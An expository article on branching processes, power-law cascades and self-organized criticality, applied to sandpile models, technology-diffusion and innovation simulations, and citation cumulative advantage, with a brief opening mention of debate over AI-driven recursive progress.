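# Near-critical cascades, power-law bursts and self-organized criticality in science, technology and AI progress

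## How a chain of events behaves near its critical point

Near-critical cascades are chains of events in which each event causes, on average, about one more. Seismologists and physicists use them to model earthquakes and nuclear chain reactions. In science and technology, the events are papers, patents and inventions. For example, one laboratory publishes a method, a few others build on it, and some of their results prompt further work. Some researchers argue that science and technology keep themselves near this critical point, as a sandpile does when grains drop onto it one by one, and that progress therefore comes in bursts of all sizes. They call this self-organized criticality. Other researchers reproduce the same skewed distribution of burst sizes with mechanisms that have no critical point. People also disagree over whether AI systems that help build their successors would cause runaway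 growth, a series of bursts that end on their own, or neither.

The argument rests on a small piece of probability theory, the branching process, which a reader can follow with little more than school algebra.

### Cascades, generations and the reproduction number

Suppose a paper on a new way to grow crystals leads two other groups to write follow-up papers. One of these has no follow-ups. The other prompts three more papers, which have none either. The first paper and its five descendants form a cascade, which physicists call an avalanche. Its size is six, counting the first paper. The first paper is generation zero, the next two are generation one, and the last three are generation two. If each follow-up appears two years after the paper it builds on, the generation time is two years.

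The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further events that one event directly produces. Because R is an average over many events, a single cascade reveals little about it. *Branching processes* (Roch, 2023) sets out the standard model, the Galton-Watson process, in which each event draws its number of successors at random from the same distribution, independently of the others. Generation t then has R^t members on average.

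A cascade's behavior depends on R, the average number of events that each event directly triggers. When R is below one (subcritical), each generation is on average smaller than the last and every cascade stops. When R is above one (supercritical), the average generation size grows exponentially and a cascade has some chance of never stopping. When R is exactly one (critical), the average stays at one event per generation, but every cascade still eventually stops, unless each event always triggers exactly one other.

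*Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) compares the process to dominoes arranged in a tree, where a falling piece may knock over none, one or several of the pieces behind it. The Japanese seismologist Michio Otsuka used a model of this kind for earthquakes in the early 1970s. The mathematics dates from a century earlier, when Francis Galton wanted to know why prominent Victorian families died out. The clergyman Henry William Watson solved most of the problem but wrongly concluded that every family must die out whatever its R. During the Second World War, David Hawkins and Stanislaw Ulam rederived the total size of a cascade at Los Alamos, this time for neutrons.

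R measures growth per generation, so a cascade's speed also depends on how long each generation lasts. At R = 1.01, the average size of a generation doubles in about 70 generations, which takes about 70 years if a generation lasts a year and under six years if it lasts a month.

### How large a cascade grows

To get exact numbers one has to choose a distribution for the successors. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts that arise when a great many people each have a small, independent chance of responding. For Poisson successors, the chance that a cascade has exactly n members in all is

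P(n) = e^(−Rn) × (Rn)^(n−1) / n!

Van der Hofstad's lecture notes, *Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, contain the result. In a cascade of n members, every member except the first has one parent, so the members must produce exactly n − 1 successors in total. The total number of successors of n members is also Poisson, with mean Rn, and it equals n − 1 with probability e^(−Rn)(Rn)^(n−1)/(n−1)!. This probability is too high because it includes sequences in which the cascade would have died out before the nth member. If one writes the successor counts in a ring, exactly one of the n possible starting places keeps the cascade going to the end. Dividing by n therefore gives the correct probability, e^(−Rn)(Rn)^(n−1)/n!.

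The mean size of a cascade is the sum of the average sizes of its generations, 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1−R) when R is below one. At R = 0.9 the average cascade has ten members.

Averages conceal most of what matters here, though, and a rearrangement of the formula brings it out. Write P₁(n) for the chance of size n when R is exactly one. Then, for any R,

P(n) = (1/R) × e^(−n/c) × P₁(n), with c = 1/(R − 1 − ln R)

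The sizes of every Poisson cascade follow the critical law multiplied by an exponential factor with cutoff size c. Well below c, this factor is close to 1, so cascade sizes are distributed almost as they are in a critical system. Beyond c, large cascades become exponentially rare. Near R = 1 the cutoff is roughly 2/(1−R)², so halving the distance to the critical point doubles the mean cascade size but quadruples the cutoff.

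### What happens at R = 1

At the critical point the brake disappears, because R − 1 − ln R is then zero. What remains is P₁(n), and for n beyond the first few this is very nearly

P₁(n) ≈ 0.4 × n^(−3/2)

This is a power law with exponent 3/2: the frequency of events of size n falls as n to a fixed negative power. A cascade of 1,000 members is about 32 times rarer than one of 100, and a cascade of 100,000 is about 32 times rarer than one of 10,000. The ratio is the same at every scale, and Corral and Font-Clos point out that the power law is the only kind of function with this property. Nobody can sensibly ask how big a typical critical cascade is. (They make the same remark about a traveller who asks how big the earthquakes usually are in a new country.)

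Power laws are one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are far more common than under a bell curve. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) uses a slightly stricter definition, which requires extreme values to be more likely than under an exponential distribution.

When the exponent is as low as 3/2, the mean is infinite, so the average of a growing sample never settles. Corral and Font-Clos show this for earthquakes, whose exponent is about 1.67. The running average of earthquake size since 1980 jumped when the great Sumatra earthquake struck at the end of 2004. Large cascades also contain most of the events. In a critical system, cascades of 1,000 to 10,000 events contain more than twice as many events as all smaller cascades together, even though half of all cascades have only one or two events.

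The duration of a cascade at R = 1 follows a power law with exponent 2. Garcia-Millan, Font-Clos and Corral (2014), in *Finite-size scaling of survival probability in branching processes*, calculate the chance that a cascade is still going after t generations. At R = 1 this chance is about 2/(σ²t), where σ² is the variance of the number of successors. For Poisson successors the variance is one, so the chance is about 2/t. The chance that a cascade lasts exactly t generations therefore falls as 1/t².

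The few critical cascades that last a long time grow large, which explains the bursts and connects the laws for duration and size. After 100 generations, about 2% of critical cascades are alive. The average across all cascades, including those that have died out, is still one member per generation, so the survivors must average about 50 members in that generation. After 1,000 generations, 0.2% are alive, with about 500 members each. A cascade that lasts t generations thus has a total size of the order of t². Since the chance of lasting t generations falls as 1/t, the chance of reaching size n falls as 1/√n, as the size law's exponent of 3/2 requires.

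### Five values of R

The formulas above give the following figures for Poisson successors.

| R | Mean size | Standard deviation | Cutoff | Reach 100 members | Reach 10,000 members | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | about 5 | about 2 in 100 billion | practically none | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | about 187 | 1.7% | practically none | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 995 | about 19,900 | 7.1% | 0.17% | 0 |
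| 1 | infinite | infinite | none | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0 |
| 1.01 | infinite | infinite | about 20,100, for those that stop | 8.9% | 2.1% | about 2% |

At R = 0.5, a cascade of 100 events is almost impossible. At R = 0.9, where ten events trigger nine more on average, large cascades occur, but the cutoff is still in the hundreds. At R = 0.99, the standard deviation of cascade size is ten times the mean, yet half the cascades have no more than two events. A researcher who collected a few hundred such cascades would see a power law over about four orders of magnitude, if the sample happened to reach that far, and could easily conclude that the system was critical. It would in fact be subcritical, but the difference would matter only to someone interested in cascades larger than 20,000 events.

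### Why a critical system bursts and a supercritical one can run away

At R = 1, each event in a cascade triggers one more on average, and chance determines how large the cascade grows. Most cascades end early, and 37% consist of the first event alone. A few happen to reach several hundred live members and then take a long time to die out, because several hundred lines of descent are unlikely to end together. An observer sees long stretches of small cascades, then a large burst that ends without anyone stopping it.

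Above R = 1 a cascade grows on average, though only slowly when R is 1.01. For Poisson successors, the chance that it never stops, which Roch writes as ζ, solves the equation 1 − e^(−Rζ) = ζ. This chance is about 2% at R = 1.01 and close to 2(R − 1) just above the critical point. Garcia-Millan and colleagues give the general rule there as 2(R − 1) divided by the variance in the number of successors. More uneven successor numbers therefore make a runaway less likely at the same R, because more cascades fail at the first step.

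A cascade with R = 1.01 and one live member eventually dies out 98% of the time. With 100 live members the probability is 14%, and with 500 it is about 1 in 20,000. Chance outweighs the 1% average growth per generation until the cascade has a few hundred live members. After 100 generations, the cascades still alive at R = 1.01 have about 85 members each, against 50 at R = 1, a difference few observers would notice. After 1,000 generations they have about a million each, against 500.

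Before then, the two kinds of system look alike because of a duality theorem, proved in Van der Hofstad's notes: the cascades that stop at some R above one follow exactly the same law as all the cascades at a matching R below one. For R = 1.01 the match is about 0.990. The chance of a cascade of exactly n members differs between R = 0.99 and R = 1.01 by only about 2% for every n from one to a thousand, so records of finished cascades are almost no help in telling which side of the critical point a system is on. The share of cascades that reach 100 members is 7.1% at R = 0.99 and 8.9% at R = 1.01, but detecting that difference takes well over a thousand complete cascades. The share that reach 10,000 differs by a factor of more than ten, but by then the runaway is under way.

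Corral and Font-Clos call the model unrealistic when it lets a cascade grow forever, since outside factors must eventually stop the growth. The model does not specify what those factors are or when they act.

### Uneven successors and a changing R

Much of this holds without the Poisson assumption. Corral and Font-Clos report that the exponent 3/2 appears at the critical point for any successor distribution with a finite variance, a result they credit to the mathematician Richard Otter in 1949. *Field-theoretic approach to the universality of branching processes* (2018) uses a different method to derive the same exponent, the same mean of 1/(1−R) and an exponential cutoff. Its simulations with two other successor distributions agree with these results. The approximation breaks down only for the smallest cascades.

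The 1/t law assumes that the number of successors has finite variance, which is less secure for scientific papers because a few of them attract enormous numbers of successors. *Temporal profiles of avalanches on networks* (2016) examines successor numbers that follow a power law up to a very high limit. When the exponent of that power law is 2.3, the chance of survival first falls roughly as t^(−3.3), far faster than 1/t, and follows 1/t only after many generations. An exponent estimated from short records of such a system would be wrong even if R were exactly one.

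Marković and Gros describe a version in which R takes a new random value in each generation, as it might in research if funding or fashion changed from year to year. The system is then critical when the average of ln R is zero. Power laws are no longer guaranteed. In one family of such models that they cite, the power law for sizes gains a logarithmic correction, while the one for durations still holds.

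Different kinds of event can also have different numbers and kinds of successors. Roch handles this with a table of the average number of successors of each kind that each kind of event produces. The largest eigenvalue of the table plays the role of R. If each paper in either of two fields prompts an average of 0.8 papers in its own field and 0.4 in the other, R is 1.2, even though counting only successors within each field would make both look well below critical.

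### Reading a log-log plot

Researchers usually look for power laws on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, where each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. If the frequency of size s falls as s^(−α), the points lie on a straight line that drops α steps for every step to the right. For a critical branching process, the line has slope −3/2 for sizes and −2 for durations.

Many published plots instead show the share of events at least as large as s. This cumulative curve is smoother, and its slope is shallower by one, at −1/2 for critical cascade sizes and −1 for durations. Mixing up the two kinds of plot puts the exponent off by one, which is enough to make a critical system look non-critical. An exponential cutoff bends the curve downward at its right-hand end. A supercritical system produces a separate group of huge cascades, but they appear only if the record runs long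 enough for them to grow that large.

A straight line on a log-log plot is weak evidence of a critical point by itself. Marković and Gros plot a power law beside a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve) and a heavier-tailed relative of the log-normal, and all three look straight over a limited range. They recommend formally fitting and comparing rival distributions on data that span several orders of magnitude. Few records of invention span that much, and even a genuine power law can come from processes with no critical point.

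## The case that technology drives itself to a critical point

A branching process is critical only when R equals one. If chance set each research field's R, very few fields would be close enough to one to produce bursts of every size. Self-organized criticality answers this problem, because some systems move their own R towards one and keep it there without anyone tuning them. The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced the idea in 1987 with a toy model of a sandpile. Economists and computer scientists have since built models in which new technologies replace the sand.

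### The sandpile, rule by rule

Turcotte (1999), in *Self-organized criticality*, a review of the field's first decade, describes the model as a square grid of boxes that follows a few rules:

1. At each step, one grain drops into a box chosen at random.
2. A box that reaches four grains topples and gives one grain to each of its four neighbours.
3. A box at the edge has fewer than four neighbours, so some of its grains fall off the grid. A box on a side loses one grain and a corner box loses two.
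4. Toppling goes on until every box holds fewer than four grains. Only then does the next grain drop.

Turcotte gives an example on a three-by-three grid, where a box topples once it holds four grains. The first four grains land without moving anything. The fifth lands in the middle box, which already holds three, and that box topples. This brings all four side boxes to four grains, so they topple too, giving the four corners and the middle box enough grains to topple as well.

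| Moment | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Grains on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fifth grain lands | 2 3 3 | 3 4 3 | 2 3 2 | 25 |
| The middle box has toppled | 2 4 3 | 4 0 4 | 2 4 2 | 25 |
| The four side boxes have toppled | 4 0 5 | 0 4 0 | 4 0 4 | 21 |
| The corners and the middle box have toppled | 0 3 1 | 3 0 3 | 0 3 0 | 13 |

The cascade has ten topplings in three generations of one, four and five, and 12 grains fall off the grid. Turcotte topples the boxes one at a time in a different order and ends with the same grid, because the order of toppling never affects the final state. The physicist Deepak Dhar proved this in 1990.

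The next grain lands on the middle box of the top row, which holds three. That box topples and one grain falls off the grid, but no other box topples. The previous grain caused ten topplings and this one caused only one, although the two grains were identical. The size of each cascade depended on how the earlier grains had left the grid.

On a 50-by-50 grid, Turcotte finds that the frequency of cascades involving A boxes falls almost exactly as 1/A. In the larger simulations he cites, the same power law holds on grids of every size, for cascades ranging from a single box to the whole grid. The exponent is lower than the 3/2 of a branching process, whose branches never meet, because neighbouring topplings drop grains into the same boxes.

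### Why the pile tunes itself

The pile becomes critical even though its rules contain no number to tune except the size of the grid. A box topples when it has collected four grains, and it gives away four grains when it topples, so in the long run each grain that arrives accounts for a quarter of a toppling. A toppling away from the edge sends four grains to other boxes and so leads to one further toppling on average. R is therefore exactly one everywhere inside the grid.

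R is lower at the edge of the grid. A box on a side passes on only three grains when it topples, so R = 0.75, and a corner box passes on two, so R = 0.5. The average R for the whole grid depends on how often a moving grain falls off. On a three-by-three grid, almost one moving grain in three does, and R averages about 0.7. On a 50-by-50 grid, about one in 380 does, and R averages about 0.997. On a 500-by-500 grid, about one in 35,000 does. A larger sandpile therefore comes closer to the critical point, and the distance to the edge sets the cutoff.

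This calculation assumes a settled pile, in which one grain leaves on average for each grain that lands. The pile reaches that state whether it starts nearly empty or overfull. On a nearly empty grid, a toppling box rarely has neighbours with three grains, so R is far below one. Cascades stay small, few grains reach the edge, and the grid fills up. On an overfull grid, each toppling triggers more than one other on average, so cascades sweep to the edge and carry grains off until the grid has thinned out. On a large grid, the average settles near 2.1 grains per box, with fluctuations around that value.

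The result depends on grains arriving slowly, cascades running fast and the edge letting grains out. If grains landed while boxes were still toppling, separate cascades would merge into a continuous flow, and no one could measure their individual sizes. If no grain could leave, the grid would fill until a cascade started that never ended.

Where the grains are lost also matters. In the ordinary sandpile, they disappear only at the edge, which is far from most boxes on a large grid. If every toppling instead destroyed one in a hundred of the grains it moved, R could never exceed 0.99 in a settled pile, and the power law would end at a fixed cutoff, however large the grid.

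### What counts as self-organized criticality

Physicists have no agreed definition of self-organized criticality. Turcotte calls a rigorous definition elusive and offers a working one, in which some measure of the system "fluctuates about a state of marginal stability" while a steady input produces a series of events whose sizes follow a power law. In the sandpile model, that measure is the average number of grains per box.

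A model forest shows how this differs from an ordinary critical point. In the site-percolation model, a modeller plants trees at random on an empty grid, and neighbouring trees form clusters. Clusters of all sizes, with a power-law distribution, appear only when trees fill about 59% of the grid, so the modeller has to stop planting at that density to see them. The result changes if sparks also fall occasionally and each spark that hits a tree burns its whole cluster. Planting slowly joins small clusters into large ones, and fires remove mostly the large ones. The forest then settles, without anyone choosing the density, into a state in which the smaller fires follow a power law.

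Many natural hazards also build up slowly and release suddenly. According to Turcotte, stress along geological faults builds up over hundreds or thousands of years and is released in seconds, and forests accumulate fuel for a long time before it burns. Earthquakes, wildfires and landslides all have power-law size distributions, but their exponents don't match those of the simple models. The sandpile model has an exponent near 1, while the exponent is about 2 for earthquakes by area and 2.3 to 3.3 for landslides. The models may have the right general mechanism, but they leave out something that determines how common large events are.

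Turcotte reports that laboratory sandpiles produced power laws in some experiments and other distributions in others, and that only some of the many variants of the sandpile model behave like the original. The 1987 paper also proposed the sandpile as an explanation of 1/f noise, a common pattern in nature in which the strength of a fluctuation is inversely proportional to its frequency. Later simulations found that the strength in the sandpile falls with roughly the square of the frequency. The power law for cascade sizes held up, but slow input and sudden slides evidently do not produce it in every system.

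### From sand to technology

Technology has a slow drive, because people keep having ideas and making small improvements. It also has thresholds, since a firm will keep a somewhat outdated machine until the benefit of a new one exceeds the cost and trouble of changing. Once the firm changes, its suppliers and customers may have to change too.

The relief is harder to find in technology. The sandpile argument for R = 1 depends on sand being conserved, because a box gives away exactly as many grains as it took to topple it. But ideas aren't conserved, since a paper that prompts two others is not used up and may prompt another ten later. The claim that technology organizes itself to a critical point therefore requires some other process that lowers R when it is above 1 and raises it when it is below 1.

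If such a process exists, large bursts of innovation would not need an extraordinary invention to start them, just as an ordinary grain caused the ten topplings. Kasmire and Korhonen describe this view in the Computational Model Library entry for Adder, their simulation of evolving technology. They write that almost every step in innovation is incremental, but the critical state allows some steps to have radical effects. Inventions that nobody uses can still become building blocks for later ones. Such a process would also explain why it is so hard to predict which invention will matter.

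Some data also support this idea. For instance, *The mechanisms of self-organised criticality in social processes of knowledge creation* (2017) reports power-law cascades in records of how people build knowledge together and interprets them as compatible with self-organized dynamics. The models can show more than such records because their builders know every rule and can change one at a time.

### Upgrading to stay compatible

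The model in *Self-organized criticality in evolutionary systems with local interaction* (Arenas, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues, 1999) places agents in a ring. Each agent has a numerical technology level and works on joint projects with the neighbour on either side. An agent earns more at a higher level but less when its level differs from a neighbour's, as when two offices exchange files but run different versions of the same software.

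An agent at level a receives a payoff of a from each neighbour, minus a penalty if their levels differ. The penalty is k₁(1 − e^(−Δ)) if she is ahead by a gap Δ, and k₂(1 − e^(−Δ)) if she is behind by Δ. Both penalties grow with the gap but level off, so the penalty for a very large gap is little more than for a large one. The results depend only on the difference k = k₁ − k₂, which measures how much worse it is to be ahead of a neighbour than behind.

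The model then alternates between a slow process and a fast one. In the slow process, a randomly chosen agent's level rises by a random amount between 0 and 1. In the fast process, each of her neighbours either keeps her own level or copies a neighbour's, whichever gives the higher payoff. Their neighbours respond in turn, until nobody wants to change. Then the slow process upgrades another agent. The size of a cascade is the number of agents whose level has changed by the end.

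To see when an upgrade spreads, suppose that all agents are at the same level and one of them moves ahead by Δ. Her neighbour now has one partner ahead of him and one level with him. By following her, he earns an extra Δ from each partner, 2Δ in all. He no longer pays k₂(1 − e^(−Δ)) for being behind her, but he starts to pay k₁(1 − e^(−Δ)) for being ahead of the partner on his other side. Following pays if

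k < 2Δ / (1 − e^(−Δ))

The right-hand side is 2 for a tiny upgrade and 3.164 for the largest, Δ = 1, so every upgrade spreads around the whole ring when k is at most 2, and no single upgrade can spread from a level start when k is above 3.164.

But gaps can add up. At k = 4, the neighbour follows once the gap reaches about 1.6, which takes a lone agent about four upgrades on average. The differences between agents' levels play the role of the sandpile's slope. They grow with each upgrade that nobody copies, until an agent finds it worth jumping, which may make it worthwhile for the next agent to jump too.

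In the simulations, the whole ring moves in step for k up to 2, and every cascade is as large as the population. Cascade sizes vary when k is between 2 and about 3.5, but they follow a power law only from about 3.5 to about 30. At k = 4, Arenas and colleagues found the same power law in each population they tested, from 1,024 to 32,768 agents. Above 30, large cascades become exponentially rare, and when k is extremely large the agents ignore one another and every cascade has one member. This corresponds to R above one at low k and below one at very high k.

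#### Why progress is fastest near the critical point

Arenas and colleagues also measured how much the population advances per change of level, which would matter to a firm that had to buy new equipment with each change. They divided the total rise in technology levels by the total number of changes. At both extremes, this rate is 0.5, the average size of a random upgrade. If everyone always follows, all agents change level at every step, and the steps average 0.5. If nobody follows, each agent climbs alone, again by an average of 0.5 at a time.

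In the critical range the rate is higher because an agent who has waited can skip several levels at once. The total advance in a cascade grows roughly as its size to the power 1.2, so a cascade of 1,000 agents produces about four times as much advance per agent as a cascade of one. Larger populations allow larger cascades, so they also advance faster. When the exponent of the cascade size distribution is below 2, the rate grows as the population to the power 0.2, and a tenfold increase in population raises it by almost 60%. This benefit shrinks as the size distribution gets steeper, and it disappears once the exponent passes about 2.2.

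The rate is highest near k = 3.5, the lower edge of the critical range, below which the power law no longer holds. The power of 1.2 is the same for every k in that range, but a larger k makes small cascades more common, and these bring less advance per agent.

That result supports the most interesting argument for self-organization. Suppose that many organizations use technologies with different values of k, and the ones that advance fastest survive or attract imitators. Selection would then push k towards the edge of the critical range. This would be a real counterpart to the grains falling off the sandpile, because it would correct k whether it was too high or too low. However, Arenas and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not simulate it. It also assumes that organizations care about advance per purchase, but a firm in a race may prefer to advance quickly at any price.

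#### What the modellers chose

In this model, random upgrades are the slow drive, and imitation provides the relief by closing the gaps between neighbours. The unevenness of the ring grows to a steady level and stays there, whatever the starting state. *Self-organized evolution in socio-economic environments*, a short account of the same model by Arenas, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues, goes further and claims that the system always organizes itself to achieve the best performance, meaning the best for a given k. The modellers still pick k, but they can pick almost any value between 3.5 and 30 rather than having to hit one exact value.

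Two other modelling choices matter as much. First, an agent who has upgraded never goes back below that level, even if nobody follows her. Arenas and colleagues explain this as lasting optimism. Without this rule, and with k above 3.164, agents would undo every upgrade and a ring that started level would never advance. Second, each cascade finishes before the next upgrade arrives. Arenas and colleagues call this assumption extreme but common in the field, and say that the long-run behaviour would be similar if imitation were much faster than innovation.

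The main results also depend on the network. They held on a two-dimensional grid and on small-world networks, where a few long-distance links shorten the path between any two agents, although the range of k in which everyone moves together was much wider on the small-world networks. They fail when every agent is connected to every other. Upgrades then accumulate without effect until they pass a threshold, and the whole population moves at once. Bursts of all sizes need agents who look mainly at a few neighbours, so a technology that only works if all its users switch together should not produce them.

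### Firms that follow recent success

Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen's *A percolation model of innovation in complex technology spaces* (2005) represents possible technologies as points on a lattice, where chance decides which are workable. Innovators search at random near the best-practice frontier, the best technologies already in use. If they can only search a short distance ahead, they may find nothing workable and get stuck. A longer search radius makes getting stuck less likely and raises the rate of innovation, up to a plateau. When a large share of the points are workable, however, innovation slows over a range of intermediate radii because innovators duplicate one another's research.

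Whether innovation sizes follow a power law depends on the share of workable points in the lattice. Most paths end soon if few points are workable, while the frontier can advance nearly everywhere if most are. Near the critical percolation probability, where the workable points only just connect across the lattice, there are paths of every length, and innovation sizes may resemble a Pareto distribution, which is a power law.

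As in the forest without fires, the modeller sets the probability, and nothing in the model moves it towards the critical value. *Towards a physics of evolution* presents a similar model, in which technologies combine to create and destroy other technologies. As the modellers raise one density setting from 0.01 to 0.1, the system goes from sparse to full. At 0.056 it flips back and forth between the two states, and the changes in diversity follow a power law whenever the system spends enough time in the fuller state. A defender of self-organized criticality has to explain why the real economy would be at such a setting.

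Silverberg and Verspagen offer an explanation in later work. They replaced the division into workable and unworkable technologies with a range of difficulties drawn from a log-normal distribution, so some technologies take far more research than others. They also gave firms a research and development (R&D) budget that grows with each success. Then they compared two kinds of firm on the same lattice. Fixed firms stay in one region of the technology space, while mobile firms tend to move to wherever nearby progress has recently been fastest.

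The fixed firms produced innovations whose sizes were roughly log-normal, without a heavy tail. The mobile firms produced a far more skewed distribution that followed a power law over at least a factor of a hundred, with a slope of around one. Silverberg and Verspagen first reported a slope of almost exactly one for all settings, but corrected this to around one for a wide range of settings. They had also originally found that mobile firms innovate faster only when technologies are easier on average or vary more in difficulty, but in the corrected simulations mobile firms innovated faster in every case.

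This is the cleanest comparison among the technology models, because the two cases differ only in whether firms can move. Letting them move has the same effect as going from percolation to forest fires, in that a model that needed the right probability to produce a power law now produces one over a wide range of settings. A log-normal distribution can look like a power law when the data span only a factor of a hundred, but the same researchers, using the same lattice, found that the fixed firms' results looked log-normal, so they are less likely to have mistaken one for the other.

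In this model, R&D spending is the slow drive because it gradually wears down difficult technologies until one is achieved. The closest equivalent to relief is firms leaving regions where progress has stalled. Firms' clustering rises quickly and then fluctuates around a high level, much like the number of grains per box in the sandpile.

Unlike the sandpile, where a grain falling off the edge makes the next cascade smaller, firms that move towards success reinforce it. The inference that firms reach a critical point rests mainly on the power law, because there is no equivalent of the sandpile's balance between grains added and grains lost to show why R should be one. Silverberg and Verspagen still had to choose the average difficulty, its spread, how far firms can see and how fast they move, but none of these needs an exact value.

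### Circuits that make other circuits obsolete

*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) models technology without firms. W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that people build new technologies out of existing ones. For example, the triode vacuum tube made the amplifier possible, the amplifier led to the oscillator, and these led to radio transmitters and receivers. He and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak wanted to see whether a computer could build up a technology in the same way.

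The technologies in the model are logic circuits, which turn one set of ones and zeros into another. The computer usually begins with a single component, a NAND gate, whose output is zero only when both its inputs are one. It also has a list of needs, which are useful functions such as comparing or adding two numbers. In each step the computer selects up to 12 existing circuits, wires them together at random and tests the result. If the new circuit comes closer to meeting a need than the existing ones, or does the same job with fewer parts, the computer keeps it. The new circuit then replaces the old one everywhere, including inside other circuits, and becomes available as a component for later ones.

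Useful circuits emerge in clusters. Once the computer has found a circuit for OR, which gives a one if either input is one, versions with three, four and five inputs follow quickly. The runs produced circuits as complicated as a four-bit adder within 250,000 steps. One run, given a shorter list of needs chosen to help with addition, found an eight-bit adder within 64,000 steps. Random search alone would almost certainly have failed, since an eight-bit adder is one of more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs.

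When Arthur and Polak removed one of the simpler needs from the shorter list, the full adder, which adds two bits and a carry, the computer did not find even a two-bit adder in a million steps. With the full adder on the list, it sometimes found the two-bit adder first, because circuits that partly solve one problem also help with the other. Inventions in this model therefore depend on earlier inventions, as the idea of a cascade requires.

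The cascades that Arthur and Polak measured run in the other direction. If circuit 124 is used only as a component of circuit 136, it disappears when the computer finds a better way to do what 136 does. Some of 124's components may then have no use either and disappear too, and so on down the network. Arthur and Polak call these cascades gales of destruction, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote about new technologies sweeping away old ones. In the average over 20 runs, the number of circuits that become obsolete together follows a power law.

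Arthur and Polak acknowledge that the range of sizes is short, because the network never contains many technologies. They call the result "suggestive" of self-organized criticality when they present it, but a strong indication in their conclusion. The short range supports the more cautious wording. They also have no size distribution for the cascades that matter most for progress, in which one new circuit makes many others possible. New technologies could appear at a fairly steady pace even if old ones disappear in bursts of every size.

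The slow drive here is random wiring, which continues at a constant rate throughout a run. The relief is the removal of circuits that are no longer used. R would be the average number of components that lose their last use when one circuit is removed. It would be high if each circuit had many parts that no other circuit used, and low if circuits shared most of their parts. Arthur and Polak don't identify anything that would hold R at one.

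Arthur and Polak did have to choose some numbers, such as the largest number of circuits to combine in one step and the probability of picking a primitive part rather than a more complicated one, but their results were not particularly sensitive to these choices when they tried many other values. None of these numbers moves the system across a critical point, as k does for Arenas and colleagues, so in that respect their model is more like the sandpile. The list of needs has a much larger influence, but on what the computer manages to build. They found that the process worked best when complicated needs could be met by repeating simple patterns, and did worse when they replaced the useful functions with random ones.

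### Waves across a whole economy

The economists Andergassen, Nardini and Ricottilli apply self-organized criticality to larger groups of industries in *Innovation Waves, Self-organised Criticality and Technological Convergence*. They connect it with waves of innovation and with technological convergence, in which different industries come to rely on the same technologies. They draw on the model of Arenas and colleagues and on earlier work by Bak, the physicist Kan Chen and the economists Jose Scheinkman and Michael Woodford, which used self-organized criticality to explain how small, independent shocks to single sectors can add up to swings in the whole economy. In that earlier model, new orders are the slow drive, and firms' inventories absorb them. A firm orders from its suppliers only when its inventory runs out, so most chains of orders stop after a step or two, but a few spread through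 a large part of the economy.

*Technological innovation, business cycles and self-organized criticality in market economies* (2012) offers the most ambitious hypothesis, that chain reactions from innovation, which create some businesses and destroy others, do much to determine the length and depth of booms and recessions. The researchers tested it with a two-dimensional version of the Bak-Sneppen model, which Bak and Kim Sneppen devised for the evolution of species.

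In the standard version, every site on a grid has a random fitness value. At each step, the site with the lowest value and its neighbours all get new random values, so a strong neighbour can end up with a low value and be the next to be replaced. After a long time, nearly all the sites are above a threshold that nobody set, and replacements come in bursts whose sizes follow a power law. The slow drive is the constant replacement of the weakest site, and the new random values act as the relief. The model has no parameter to tune, but it assumes that the weakest site in the whole system is always replaced first.

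The 2012 model produced fluctuations very similar to those in the gross domestic product (GDP) of the wealthy countries in the OECD. This similarity makes innovation a possible cause of business cycles, but it is weak evidence that innovation is the actual cause. Interest rates, oil prices and wars also move GDP, and the model would match the data equally well if some other kind of chain reaction were responsible.

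## The case that power laws in innovation need no critical point

Most of the evidence so far for self-organized criticality in technology is a power law, either in the sizes of innovations or in the number of circuits that become obsolete together. But many processes without a critical point also produce power laws, so a power law alone is not good evidence of one. The economist Herbert Simon (1955), in *On a class of skew distribution functions*, found the same skewed curve in the frequency of words in prose, the number of papers per scientist, city populations, incomes and the number of species per genus. He suspected that the only thing these had in common, if anything, was the kind of chance process behind them. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) lists critical states as one of several sources of power laws. The physicist Mark Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and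 Zipf's law*, describes it as conventional wisdom that different mechanisms apply to different cases.

### What is cited gets cited

In Simon's explanation of word frequencies, a writer adds one word at a time. With probability p, the next word is new. Otherwise the writer repeats a word picked at random from the text so far, so a word that has occurred ten times is ten times as likely to be picked as one that has occurred once. In the long run, the number of words that occur x times falls as x to the power −[1 + 1/(1−p)]. If one word in ten is new, the exponent is about −2.1. *The common patterns of nature* (2009) uses this result as its simple example of a power law.

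The historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied the same idea to citations in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*. Readers are more likely to come across a paper that others already cite, so it collects more citations. In Price's model, however, going uncited does not make a paper less likely to be cited later.

New papers have no citations, so under a strict version of the rule they would never get any. Newman's version therefore gives each paper a head start c, so that its chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to its weight, k + c, where k is its number of citations. If each new paper cites m others, the weights of n papers add up to n(m + c), and each new paper adds on average a fraction m/[n(m + c)] to the weight of every existing one. Luck aside, the weight of the i-th paper then grows as (n/i)^β, with β = m/(m + c). The share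 of papers whose weight has grown more than x-fold is x^(−1/β), and the frequency of papers with k citations falls with the exponent

α = 2 + c/m

Newman applies this to papers published in 1981, which had received 8.6 citations each on average by 1997. The measured exponent is about 3, which requires c to be about 8.6 as well. Price had assumed c = 1, which would give an exponent of 2.1, but Newman sees no very good reason for that choice. Because Newman infers c from the measured exponent, the model's agreement with that exponent is not evidence for the mechanism.

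The rule also doesn't explain well why papers of the same age differ so much in citations. In the calculation above, the most cited papers are the oldest, but the papers in Newman's data all appeared in 1981. With c = 8.6, papers of one age that average 8.6 citations would have a standard deviation of only about 4. Even with c = 1, about two papers in 100 million would reach 160 citations, yet a few thousand of the 1981 papers did. Cumulative advantage probably affects citation counts, and Newman calls it the most widely accepted theory for them, but something else must make papers of the same age so unequal.

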